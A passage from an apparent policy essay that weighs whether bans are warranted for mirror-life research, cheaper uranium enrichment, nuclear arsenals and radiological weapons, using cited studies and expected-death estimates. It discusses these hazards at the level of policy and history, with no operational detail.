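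The number of meetings somewhat exaggerates how many institutions reached the same concern independently, because the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund approached the National Academies about mirror biology and helped pay for the Arizona and Nevada meeting. Still, official bodies have taken the warning seriously. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, and that further progress could lower the cost and widen the range of people who might try. In October, the European Commission's ethics advisers judged in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Advances and risks in mirror life research* that preventing mirror life is more advisable than relying on countermeasures after its creation. A US ban on research funding also covers mirror life.

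Other scientists think this reaction is premature. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, called the concerns "very theoretical" and said it was too early to ban research and funding, according to Wikipedia. Sven Klussmann, whose company develops drugs from mirror nucleic acids, warned against restricting research too early. David Van Valen, who founded a company that develops mirror peptide drugs, thinks most of the concerns are overblown. Klussmann and Van Valen know the field well and could lose money from broad restrictions. But commercial interest doesn't determine a scientist's opinion, since Kay also specializes in mirror drugs and opposes making mirror life.

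*How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports similar doubts. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell University, said that going from single-handed chemistry to a self-replicating organism would be "an enormous leap", and that nobody knows whether such an organism would survive outside controlled conditions. Another expert dismissed the threat because no one had ever come close to making mirror life.

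That last argument shows that the danger is not immediate, but a ban could still be sensible, since forbidding something nobody can do gives up little today. Doubts about whether the organism would be dangerous matter more. Suppose a released mirror bacterium had a 1 percent chance of killing 15 percent of humanity. The expected number of deaths from a release would be about 12 million, nearly five times what Righetti expects from an epidemic of a known engineered virus. The 1 percent is a round number near the LessWrong commenter's guess, and Hanson's warning about judging technologies by their worst case applies here too. The expected deaths can justify a ban only if the ban gives up little of value, so it matters what exactly is forbidden.

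### Where to draw the line

Mirror molecules are useful because ordinary enzymes can hardly break them down. A mirror drug can therefore last longer in the body, as the American Society for Microbiology's *Mirror Bacteria* explains. Mirror proteins also seem less likely to provoke an immune response. These molecules can't reproduce by themselves, and Adamala and colleagues want research on them to continue.

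A ban would be hard to define because there is no obvious break between a useful molecule and a living cell. The Ethics Advice Mechanism describes a continuum from mirror molecules for medicine, through mirror genomes and ribosomes (the structures in which cells make proteins), to complete organisms. A ban on only complete organisms would leave nearly all research free, but it would also let a laboratory legally assemble almost everything it needed to make one. The last step might then be too quick for an enforcer to stop.

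Drawing the line earlier would give more warning but restrict more useful work. Mirror ribosomes, for example, might make it much cheaper to produce large mirror proteins for drugs, and a ban would deny them to legitimate users because somebody else might later misuse them. The loss would be greater still if the restrictions reached the biologists who are trying to build ordinary cells from scratch. TSL says that this work is critical to understanding basic biology and should not be restricted, but also proposes reviewing the rules for technologies that could help someone make mirror bacteria.

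By the end of 2025 the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund was warning that other kinds of bioscience could inadvertently make mirror life possible, according to Ireland. The main worry is that mirror chemistry and synthetic cell research could together bring mirror life closer, even if neither field aims at it. Most participants in the debate agree that nobody should create a mirror organism now, but they disagree about how much legitimate research to give up to keep it out of reach.

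### Whether defense could suffice

Buterin left mirror life out of his argument that better defenses could stop a biological attack. Some of the defenses he favors would still work against it. A filter traps particles whatever their handedness, and ultraviolet light would damage mirror DNA much as it damages ordinary DNA. Chemists could make mirror versions of existing antibiotics, which should bind to mirror targets just as well as the originals bind to ordinary ones. It would be hard to produce enough of them for billions of people and to check that they are safe.

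Early warning would need new tools, because the enzymes that laboratories use to sequence DNA in sewage cannot read the mirror form. MacKenzie, Black and Pal (2026), in *Circularly polarised luminescence (CPL) as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards*, proposed a method that relies on light instead. A technician would add a fluorescent probe to a sample and measure whether the light it gives off twists to the left or to the right. The usual measure of this twist is

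g = 2 × (I_left − I_right) / (I_left + I_right)

where I_left and I_right are the intensities of the two kinds of light. If g is zero, neither direction dominates. When the probe itself has no handedness, a mirror cell should give a g of the same size as an ordinary cell but with the opposite sign.

Researchers can develop the test without making mirror life. Even when a probe is handed, a mirror cell with that probe is the reflection of an ordinary cell with the mirror version of the probe. Researchers can therefore measure the ordinary cell with the mirror probe and reverse the sign to get the expected result for the mirror cell. MacKenzie and his colleagues at the universities of Strathclyde and Durham think a microscope using this method could identify a single mirror cell.

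The method is still a proposal. Nield (2026) reports in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that the researchers have run no tests and plan to start with ordinary cells. False alarms are a likely problem, especially since nature already contains some mirror amino acids. MacKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using several probes together. If three probes each gave a false alarm 1 percent of the time, and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong once in a million samples. In practice, an unusual sample that caused a false alarm in one probe might well cause one in the others.

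Detection would be most valuable in and around a laboratory, where a fast response might still destroy every cell. Once mirror bacteria were established in the wild, stopping transmission between people would no longer end the outbreak. Suppose people catch E infections a year from the environment, and the reproduction number between people is R. If R is below one, the yearly total is

E / (1 − R)

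Suppose E people a year catch mirror bacteria from soil, water and food, and each infected person infects R others on average. If R is 0.6, the total number of infections a year is 2.5 times E. Stopping all transmission between people would reduce R to zero but still leave the E infections from soil, water and food.

People could perhaps survive with constant treatment and protected food supplies, but nobody could give wild plants and animals the same care. In Cosmos' *the unprecedented threat of mirror life*, Kay says that protecting people would be incredibly challenging and protecting oceans or crops "unimaginable". One proposed defense is to release mirror versions of the viruses that kill bacteria. The technical report, which Hanks quotes in The Debrief, concludes that these could reduce the bacteria's maximum numbers but would have little realistic chance of averting the harm. Developing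 this defense would also require making mirror bacteria, because nobody could fully test the viruses without them.

Defense therefore fails because it would have to cover the whole living world. Better technology may not remove that requirement, though a civilization with far better technology might be able to meet it. Until someone shows how, work on defenses is useful in case someone violates the ban, but it is a poor reason to go without one.

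### Testing the case for a ban

Supporters of a ban can argue that the world would lose very little. The chemist Mark Lorch notes that even scientists in the field struggle to think of a compelling reason to make full mirror organisms, beyond curiosity. Nautilus' *What to know about mirror life* describes one plausible use, which is that mirror bacteria could make mirror drugs. Chemists can already make many of these molecules without living cells, so the world would lose a cheaper way to produce some drugs, not the drugs themselves. This argument is strong for a ban on the organisms but weakens as the ban extends to earlier stages of the research.

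The claim that the harm would be irreversible depends on the disputed stages of the argument. An escape would end on its own if mirror bacteria starved outside the laboratory, but if they established themselves in soil or seawater, removing them would probably be impossible. People eradicated smallpox by vaccinating its only host, but no one has eradicated a bacterium that lives freely in the environment. Natural predators might eventually evolve to eat mirror cells, though perhaps not for a very long time. Nobody could safely release the bacteria to test whether they would survive, and Kay and his collaborators also doubt that any laboratory could be secure enough to prevent an escape.

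Nobody is known to have a stockpile of mirror bacteria, and no army or industry depends on them. A ban would therefore be much easier to agree on than one on nuclear arms, which would require governments to give up weapons they already have. Ireland reports that the European Union, the United States and China have all funded mirror life projects, some as recently as 2019. No group is known to be working on one today, though a secret program could exist. The absence of a stockpile is a reason to act early, because the first government or laboratory to make mirror bacteria would have an interest in keeping them.

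The remaining claim is that developing mirror bacteria would take long enough for an enforcer to monitor the work. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* estimates that creating mirror microbes would cost about half a billion dollars, and Smith gives a range of $500 million to $1 billion. A project of that size needs many specialists and unusual materials. Ordinary organisms don't make most mirror building blocks, so the project would have to get them from chemists, and an enforcer could restrict that supply. At present, a lone attacker could not realistically do this work.

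This advantage will probably shrink. Drug companies have good reasons to make mirror molecules cheaper, as biologists do to make synthetic cells work, so mirror bacteria will become easier to create without anyone breaking a ban. AI could also reduce the number of specialists a project needs. Published research would look much the same whether or not somebody planned to combine the results. An enforcer would have the best chance if it began tracking the major precursors while they were still expensive and only a few laboratories could make them.

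## Nuclear explosives and cheaper ways to make their fuel

Nuclear weapons are the only candidate for a ban that has already destroyed cities, and their history is the best evidence that controlling a chokepoint can limit a technology's spread. Bostrom notes that nine states have them and that no other group is thought ever to have had one. They have stayed rare because fissile material is hard to make. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Raising that share, called enrichment, is difficult because uranium-235 is chemically almost identical to the rest. Ordinary reactor fuel contains 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, and weapons usually need about 90 percent. Plutonium, the alternative, hardly exists in nature, so governments make it in reactors and extract it from highly radioactive spent fuel.

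### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California tested whether secrecy about bomb design was also a serious barrier to an unnamed "Nth country" seeking a nuclear weapon. It asked young physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design one using only published literature. Managers communicated with the team about the design only in writing, so that nobody could reveal a secret through a facial expression.

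The project ended in 1967, after about three person-years of work. The team concluded that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon, according to the National Security Archive (2025), which has published the surviving documents. A senior Livermore scientist later told the team that their bomb would have made a blast "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima".

The historian Alex Wellerstein doubts that the design would have worked, though he found no proof either way. Censors removed the passages that would settle the question, and Livermore's own reviewers wrote that the team's confidence in the size of the explosion was unwarranted (Wellerstein 2012, *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*). The physicists were also far from typical, since the laboratory ranked them in the top quarter of American physics doctorates.

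The budget is more informative than the disputed design. Two or three people did the design work, but the plants to make the plutonium would have cost about $60 million (roughly $600 million today) and employed several hundred people. A terrorist group with a perfect design would still have lacked these plants, the most expensive part of the project. Wellerstein adds that a terrorist might settle for a much smaller explosion than an army would, which makes the design easier but still requires fissile material.

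### How governments control the material

The main legal barrier is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. It recognizes five nuclear-weapon states. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

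Inspectors check operating records, measure nuclear material, and install seals and cameras. They concentrate on the material because the last steps of building a weapon can take place in a small laboratory and are hard to observe, as *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) explains. Governments supplement these inspections with satellite images and other intelligence.

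The IAEA aims to detect the loss of one "significant quantity" of ready-to-use material within about a month. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses during production. It is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235), it is the amount that contains 25 kg of uranium-235.

Bookkeeping alone can't achieve this at a large plant. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also need seals, cameras and surprise visits. The problem is larger worldwide. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimates that the world has about 560 tonnes of separated plutonium, and 0.01 percent of that would be enough for seven bombs.

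The record is still better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and there are nine today. South Africa built weapons and gave them up. Governments have also destroyed a great deal of weapons material. Between 1993 and 2013 Russia turned 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from Soviet warheads, about 18,000 significant quantities, into fuel for American reactors, according to *World-First* (Sinha, 2026). At its peak, the fuel produced a tenth of America's electricity.

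The worst failures involved activities that governments had not declared. Inspectors largely missed Iraq's secret program until 1991. The IAEA then gained broader inspection rights, but only in countries that agree to them. The agency also failed to discover the smuggling network of A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

In other cases inspectors gave a warning but could not stop the program. CounterPunch's *Secrets and Shortcuts* (2026) recounts that North Korea expelled them and tested a bomb about four years later. Iran had enriched uranium to 60 percent before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA put that stock at about 440 kg, enough for ten significant quantities, and at the end of the year inspectors still could not confirm where it was. A global enforcer could act on such warnings more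 reliably than the IAEA can, but it would still need to find undeclared plants.

### The case against laser enrichment

Most enrichment plants today use gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate the two kinds of uranium by their small difference in mass. Laser enrichment separates them by a difference in how they absorb light. Its developers expect it to need smaller plants and less electricity.

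Bostrom would discourage research on it because of these advantages. Any method that makes weapons-grade material with less energy or a smaller plant weakens a barrier that has protected the world, and he doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power could make up for that. He thinks the world would probably be better off if enrichment became harder and more expensive.

Bostrom cites R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, who argued more cautiously in 2012, when US regulators were about to license a laser plant. According to Ploughshares' *A Watershed Moment for Proliferation* (2012), Kemp predicted that sensitive information would leak and that more countries would become interested. He asked for a study, before the technology went ahead, of whether its benefits outweighed its risks.

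In 2010, the American Physical Society petitioned the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to weigh proliferation risk explicitly when it licenses such plants, as Physics Today's *APS questions new uranium enrichment technology* (2012) reported. The commission refused, saying existing rules already covered the matter. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment was not necessarily against the technology but called commercializing it without a full analysis "crazy", according to The National Interest's *Is America About to Launch a New Wave of Nuclear Proliferation?*. The developer said it had made its own assessment but kept it confidential.

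Low uranium prices stopped the 2012 project, but demand for nuclear fuel has since revived the technology. Global Laser Enrichment, the American company developing it, completed a large-scale demonstration in 2025. Newsroom America's *NRC Licenses World's First Commercial Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant in Kentucky* (2026) reported that the NRC licensed the company's plant in Paducah on November 30, 2026, after a 16-month review, half as long as earlier reviews of commercial enrichment plants. The plant would be the first commercial laser enrichment plant in the world. Its license allows enrichment to 8 percent, far below weapons grade, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026). The company has not yet made a final investment decision but hopes to operate commercially by 2030.

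Specialists disagree about how much laser enrichment would help a secret weapons program. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment* cites a 2016 estimate that a laser plant making enough material for about one bomb a year could be smaller than a basketball court. Commercial centrifuge plants often cover tens of thousands of square meters. The comparison is partly unfair, because a centrifuge plant built to supply one bomb a year would also be small.

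Kemp's later work strengthens that objection. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that nearly every state already has the technical ability to build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s, and that a secret centrifuge program is extremely hard to detect. According to MIT News, he studied how countries had developed centrifuges and found that today's controls would not have stopped them. If he is right, laser enrichment would worsen an existing problem, and most countries have no bomb mainly because they don't want one. Kemp therefore recommends that policy focus again on governments' motives.

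*SILEX*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, takes a third position. It opposes halting the laser process it is named after, and recommends stricter export controls and new inspection methods. It warns that inspectors who know the signs of a centrifuge plant might not recognize a laser plant, which could look like any other industrial building. It also judges the technical barriers "prohibitive" for terrorist groups.

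### Whether AI would make enrichment easier to hide

AI could help a weapons program by replacing scarce engineers. Allison and Herzog point out that general-purpose models learn the relevant science because customers pay for skill in mathematics, engineering and coding, even though no company would build a model specifically for nuclear proliferation. Automated manufacturing could also let a country make parts it would otherwise have to import, so export controls would reveal less about its weapons program.

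AI also helps the people looking for such programs. It can search satellite images and trade records for suspicious patterns, and the organization that monitors nuclear tests already uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes. Allison and Herzog express the contest as a simple index:

relative advantage = P(t) − D(t)

P is the ability to hide a program at time t, and D is the ability to detect one. They start P at 20 and D at 50 because they think detection has a clear lead today. They expect P to rise steeply and then level off, as commercial technologies often do. They expect D to rise in occasional jumps, because governments have usually improved detection only after a crisis.

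If P grows by 20 percent a year and D gains ten points once, after five years, hiding overtakes detection in the seventh year. If P grows by only 5 percent a year, it is still below 33 after a decade, and detection stays ahead. Nobody can measure either quantity on such a scale, and Allison and Herzog present the index as a way to organize the argument, not as a forecast. Its most useful implication is that an enforcer should improve detection before a crisis.

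The political scientist Alexander Montgomery expects new technologies to have little net effect. His paper *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* finds that recipients gained surprisingly little from the at least 14 transfers of sensitive nuclear technology that governments made between 1958 and 2002. His main example is Khan's network. The centrifuge plans Khan stole were incomplete, described a design their owners had abandoned, and came without the designers' practical knowledge. Pakistan took six years to get its version working, while countries that developed simpler machines on their own took two years on average. Intelligence agencies could also track the shared parts, which helped them expose several programs at once.

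Allison and Herzog reply that Khan's customers failed largely because they lacked skilled people and practical knowledge, which AI might supply. They add that most countries already have people who know how to use AI. But the laboratory trials in biology showed how much can go wrong when people try to put good advice into practice, and an enrichment plant is a much larger undertaking. Even with excellent AI engineers, a secret program would have to build the plant, make it run and keep its workers quiet. Advanced robots could reduce the number of workers, who are one of the most common sources of leaks.

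The theoretical minimum energy for separating isotopes is far below what any plant uses, so enrichment may not always need a large building or power supply. But one significant quantity will always require at least 3.6 tonnes of natural uranium, however good the technology becomes, because natural uranium is only 0.7 percent uranium-235. An enforcer could therefore watch uranium mines and processing plants as well as enrichment. This would make secret programs harder but not impossible, since the world mines tens of thousands of tonnes of uranium a year and low-grade uranium is common in rock and seawater.

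Today's thermonuclear weapons use a fission explosion to ignite fusion. Allison and Herzog suggest that AI could help established nuclear powers develop pure-fusion warheads, which would need no fission stage and therefore no fissile material. Nobody is known to have built one. If somebody did, and the method became cheap, controls on uranium and plutonium would no longer be enough.

### Stopping a smuggled bomb

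If a group obtained a bomb, defense would depend on finding it before it exploded, because a nuclear explosion does most of its damage within seconds or minutes. Filters, by contrast, can protect people from a pathogen even after its release.

Many ports and border crossings have radiation detectors, but highly enriched uranium emits little radiation. In 2007 the US Congress required foreign ports to scan every container bound for the United States by 2012, but the government has repeatedly postponed the requirement because of its cost and the delays to trade. AI could make the scans faster to read, but it would not help much with the many routes into a country that bypass container ports.

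Such a system can work well enough if bombs are extremely rare, because it adds another risk of failure to a plot that was already likely to fail. It would be inadequate in the "easy nukes" scenario, for which the earlier model gave about 4,100 attacks. If searches stopped 90 percent of them, about 410 bombs would still explode and kill about 200 million people. Border searches would also miss bombs built inside the target city. Searches can therefore support control of fissile material but cannot replace that control.

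### Private possession of fissile material

While fissile material remains scarce, private groups could not build nearly enough nuclear bombs to reach the threshold for civilizational devastation. Killing 1.2 billion people at 500,000 per bomb would take 2,400 bombs and 60 tonnes of uranium-235, more than any terrorist group could acquire. The more plausible route to devastation is a war between nuclear states, which a bomb of unknown origin could start by destroying a capital during an international crisis.

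Private possession should be on the list even though a strict application of the threshold might leave it off, because the controls are part of the reason the danger is so low. The ban would also impose almost no burden, since private citizens have no use for a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and the UN Security Council has required all countries since 2004 to keep nuclear weapons and their materials away from terrorists. Some research reactors and naval vessels still run on highly enriched uranium, but they belong to governments and licensed institutions, and many of the research reactors have switched to fuel that is useless for bombs. The United States is also turning surplus weapons uranium into fuel for advanced reactors, according to NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026).

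### Compact enrichment technology

Laser enrichment does not meet the threshold today either. A plant the size of the one in NTI's example would make about one significant quantity a year, so a hundred secret plants would need 24 years to make enough material for 2,400 bombs. The technology would have to become far cheaper and simpler before individuals or small groups could devastate civilization with it.

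The nearer danger is that more governments would acquire nuclear weapons. Nine nuclear states form 36 pairs that could go to war, while 20 would form 190. Most of these pairs have no reason to fight, but each new arsenal adds chances for accident, theft and miscalculation.

The public would lose little from a ban on cheaper enrichment. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, enrichment typically accounts for no more than 5 percent of the cost of nuclear electricity, so halving its price would lower that cost by at most 2.5 percent. In 2010 Slakey and Cohen, a physicist and an economist, calculated that laser enrichment would save the average American household at most 45 cents a month, on assumptions they considered generous to the technology.

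Supporters now emphasize security of supply more than price. American reactors need about 13 million units of enrichment a year, but domestic plants produce only 4.8 million, so the country imports most of its enriched uranium, some of it from Russia. The Paducah plant could add up to 6 million units and would recover usable uranium from old waste that centrifuges cannot process economically. New centrifuge plants could also relieve the shortage, and the US government is already spending billions of dollars on several enrichment projects. A ban would therefore mainly give up the uranium recovered from waste and some of the savings. It should be limited to uranium and plutonium, because a ban on laser separation of every element would also affect work on purified silicon for quantum computers.

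A greater difficulty is that a prohibition works best before companies and governments depend on a technology, and the United States has just licensed its first commercial plant. American policy on enrichment in general is also inconsistent. Mintz and Sharp (2026), in *Balancing global uranium enrichment needs and proliferation risks*, observe that Washington has used force to stop enrichment in Iran while supporting it in South Korea and apparently leaving it open to Saudi Arabia. To preserve the fuel supply, an enforcer could allow a few large plants under constant international inspection and forbid all others, including small private or secret ones. A rule against compact plants is easier to justify as a precaution than as a response to present danger, and it should depend on how small and simple the technology becomes.

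### State arsenals

State arsenals, by contrast, may already meet the threshold. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted about 12,200 warheads in January 2025, about 9,600 of them in military stockpiles and available for use. Russia and the United States own nearly 90 percent of the total. The last treaty limiting their arsenals, New START, expired in February 2026, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

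The death toll of a nuclear war depends heavily on the climate. In the theory of nuclear winter, burning cities send soot so high that rain cannot wash it out. The soot then blocks sunlight for years, harvests fail, and more people die of hunger than from the explosions. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated the effects of several wars in the journal *Nature Food*:

| Weapons exploded | Size of each, in kilotons | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
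|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The bottom row represents a war between the United States and Russia, and the others represent wars between India and Pakistan. The bottom two wars are well above Bostrom's threshold, and the war with 250 small weapons comes close to it. The estimates may be too high even if the climate model is right, because they assume that countries stop trading food and that farmers don't adapt their crops.

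Other researchers think much less soot would reach the upper atmosphere. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, another American weapons laboratory, simulated a war with 100 small weapons and found that a nuclear winter was unlikely. Critics replied that the simulated suburb contained much less flammable material than a dense Asian city. In 2020 a Livermore team led by Benjamin Wagman found that the effect on climate depends largely on how much material burns. With little of it, the soot washes out within weeks, but with a lot, the world cools for several years. No one can test this at full scale, so estimates will probably continue to range from almost no cooling to enough to kill billions of people.

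Even without a nuclear winter, a full-scale war might pass the economic part of the threshold. The 360 million direct deaths would be less than 15 percent of humanity, but the United States, Europe and Russia produce about half of the world's output, and the collapse of trade would harm everyone else.

Arsenals also rank near the top of the list by expected harm. A 0.01 percent yearly chance of full-scale war, without nuclear winter, gives an expected toll of 36,000 deaths a year. A 0.1 percent chance, with Xia's estimate of famine, gives more than 5 million. Righetti's central estimate for epidemics of known engineered viruses was about 2,000 deaths a year. These chances of war are assumptions, but they would have to be very low for arsenals to rank below known viruses.

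The strongest argument for keeping arsenals is that they deter attacks. Nuclear powers have avoided large wars with each other since 1945, and a government that gave up its weapons might fear invasion or a rival that had hidden some. The NPT commits its members to negotiate disarmament. A newer treaty bans nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. A powerful and trusted enforcer would weaken the case for deterrence, because it could prevent invasions itself. A conventional treaty body could not promise that, so governments would be much less likely to disarm under one.

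Disarmament would also be hard to verify. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' estimate of Russia's highly enriched uranium is uncertain by about 120 tonnes, enough for more than 4,000 bombs. An enforcer could destroy every declared warhead and still not know whether a government had kept a secret reserve. It could instead limit arsenals enough to keep any war below the threshold, which on Xia's figures might mean about 100 small weapons worldwide. Hidden uranium could supply far more bombs than that, so the enforcer would have to rely mainly on monitoring missiles, submarines and bombers, which are harder to hide than bomb material.

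## Radiological weapons

Radiological weapons scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so building one takes no fissile material. The best-known kind is the dirty bomb, which spreads radioactive material with an ordinary explosive such as dynamite. A small group could plausibly build one, and many people fear radiation more than explosives. But a dirty bomb would probably kill far fewer people than is commonly believed.

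### Why scattering dilutes the harm

A nuclear bomb gets its energy from splitting or fusing atoms, while a dirty bomb has only the energy of its conventional explosive. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Dirty Bombs*, a nuclear explosion is millions of times more powerful. In most dirty bombs, the explosive would harm people more than the radiation would.

A dirty bomb contains a fixed amount of radioactive material. As the material spreads, it reaches more people, but each receives less. Radiation sickness kills only people who receive a high dose in a short time, so few people away from the explosion would be at risk of it. A contagious pathogen is far more dangerous because it multiplies as it spreads.

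Lower doses can still cause cancer years later. Radiation-protection agencies usually assume that the risk rises in proportion to the dose:

extra cancer deaths = people exposed × average dose in sieverts × 0.05

If the risk of fatal cancer is proportional to radiation dose, exposing 100,000 people to 0.01 sieverts each would eventually kill about 50 of them. At least 15,000 would die of cancer anyway. If the same material reached a million people, the average dose would be 0.001 sieverts, less than half of what people receive from natural sources in a year, but there would still be about 50 deaths. Scattering the material more widely would therefore not change the number of cancers, but it would prevent deaths from radiation sickness.

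### The Goiânia accident

The best evidence of what loose radioactive material does in a city comes from an accident in Goiânia, Brazil, in September 1987. The IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988) recounts that a private clinic had moved to new premises and left behind a radiotherapy machine containing radioactive cesium, without telling the licensing authority. Two people took part of the machine for scrap and broke open the capsule inside. The junkyard owner who bought the remains noticed that the material glowed blue in the dark. Friends and relatives came to look, several families received fragments the size of rice grains, and some people daubed the powder on their skin. After five days a number of people were ill. One of them suspected the capsule was the cause and took what was left of it to the health department.

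Four people died in the Goiânia accident within four weeks of entering hospital, and the IAEA also records 28 cases of radiation burns. Officials checked about 112,000 people and found contamination on or inside 249 of them. They evacuated 200 people from 41 houses and demolished seven houses. IRPA's *Goiania's Legacy* reports that the clean-up lasted until March 1988 and produced 3,500 cubic meters of waste, which must stay isolated for 300 years.

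Much of that waste resulted from a political decision to set strict radiation limits. Under public pressure, officials first set them at roughly a tenth of the lowest levels at which international bodies recommended action. The IAEA directly blames the limits for the volume of waste and calls their economic burden "far from insignificant".

An attack could do less or more harm than this accident. People in Goiânia handled the material for days without knowing what it was, whereas emergency crews could identify a dirty bomb soon after it exploded. But an attacker would probably choose a place with more people and more valuable property than a junkyard.

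### Estimates for a dirty bomb

Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, has modeled dirty-bomb attacks of two sizes. GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for the US Congress, published the main results in 2019, and a later GAO presentation gives the numbers of people evacuated:

| Attack | People evacuated | Deaths from the evacuation | Immediate deaths from radiation | Cost |
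|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 195,000 | 1,500 | 0 | $30 billion |
| Smaller | 102,000 | 800 | 0 | $24 billion |

The table excludes deaths from the explosion itself. Sandia National Laboratories (2017) based its estimate of evacuation deaths on the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, where moving frail and elderly people out of hospitals and care homes contributed to many deaths. In both of Sandia's cases, about one evacuee in 130 dies. Authorities could therefore prevent many of these deaths by evacuating fewer people, or by asking people to stay indoors until the extent of the danger was clear.

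The smaller attack costs nearly as much as the larger one because much of the loss comes from places that people cannot or will not use. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024) points out that residents and businesses may stay away because they fear contamination, even where there is none. According to HSToday, a 2019 accident inside one building, involving a small quantity of radioactive material, cost $150 million for that building alone.

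### How many attacks would reach the threshold

If each of the larger attacks killed 1,500 people, it would take 800,000 of them to kill 15 percent of humanity. Together they would have to displace 156 billion people, about 19 times the world's population. Even if everyone on Earth had to evacuate once, about 63 million people, less than 1 percent of humanity, would die at Sandia's death rate.

The economic part of the threshold is easier to reach, though still very far away. World output is roughly $115 trillion a year, so halving it with attacks that each do $30 billion in damage would take about 1,900 attacks a year for more than a decade. This is a rough estimate, because damage is not the same as lost output. That many attacks might frighten people into abandoning cities, or persuade them to accept higher radiation limits and return to work.

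If everyone alive could build a dirty bomb, the earlier "easy nukes" calculation would give 4,100 attacks that kill about 6 million people, compared with 2 billion for the same number of nuclear attacks. The dirty bomb attacks would cost $123 trillion, slightly more than a year of world output. Spread over ten years, that would be about a tenth of output each year, well short of half.

Nobody is known to have set off a dirty bomb against people. Iraq tested a radiological weapon in 1987 and abandoned the project, reportedly because the radiation was too weak to be useful. In 1995 Chechen separatists led a television crew to a package of radioactive cesium in a Moscow park, but they did not blow it up.

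Governments still take the possibility seriously. *White House says "no credible threat" after Iran dirty bomb report* (Backus, 2026) describes a CNN report that Iran was developing plans for a possible dirty-bomb or chemical attack in Washington. Officials disagreed about whether the intelligence was credible. Sources said the planning was meant to give Iran options and did not point to an imminent attack. Iran denied the allegations.

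### Salted bombs and the doomsday machine

Nuclear weapons could spread far more radioactivity than any dirty bomb. In a radio discussion in February 1950, the physicist Leo Szilard warned that a country could build hydrogen bombs to maximize lasting fallout, now called salted bombs or cobalt bombs. He calculated that exploding several hundred tons of fusion fuel in such bombs could kill everyone on Earth. He thought a country might want them for blackmail, since a government losing a war could threaten to kill everybody unless the winning side stopped.

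In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the American strategist Herman Kahn imagined automating this threat with a device, buried deep underground, whose only function was to destroy all human life. A computer connected to sensors across the United States would set it off if, for example, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country. Kahn supposed that it might cost $10 billion (more than $100 billion today). It would be a frightening deterrent, and a credible one because it would not depend on a president's willingness to use it. Kahn rejected it because nobody could control it well enough, and one error could kill everyone. If the chance of a fatal error were 0.1 percent a year, the expected toll at today's population would be about 8 million deaths a year.

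Whether a salted bomb could kill most people depends on how evenly the fallout spreads. Szilard assumed that it would gradually cover the whole Earth. Later in 1950 the chemist James Arnold checked the idea and found it possible in principle, but he thought the weapon would have to be enormous and doubted that the dust would spread evenly enough to kill everybody. Wind and rain would leave some regions with much less fallout than others, and people could shelter while the radioactivity decayed. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord judged that lethal fallout across the whole world would take about ten times as many ordinary nuclear weapons as exist today. He thought that deliberately killing everyone with cobalt bombs might also be beyond present abilities.

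Nuclear testing provides some evidence that fallout becomes diluted as it spreads. Countries exploded more than 500 nuclear devices in the atmosphere, with a combined force of over 400 million tons of TNT. The fallout reached every continent, but at its peak in 1963 it added only about 5 percent to the average person's natural radiation dose. Governments spread the tests over decades and did not design them to maximize lasting fallout, so the record does not rule out Szilard's weapon, but it suggests that the weapon would have to be extraordinarily large.

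The nearest known project is Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-powered torpedo. In 2015 Russian television showed a document describing a weapon meant to make an enemy's coast unusable by contaminating it with radioactive material. Vladimir Putin announced a successful test of the torpedo in October 2025. Analysts disagree about whether its warhead would produce extra fallout, but either way it threatens coasts, not the whole world.

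Unlike dirty bombs, a working doomsday machine would clearly pass the threshold. But only a government with thermonuclear weapons could build one, so an enforcer could deal with it through its controls on fissile material and state arsenals. The enforcer would have to monitor more than missiles, submarines and bombers, because a doomsday machine can stay in the country that builds it.

### Ordinary protection

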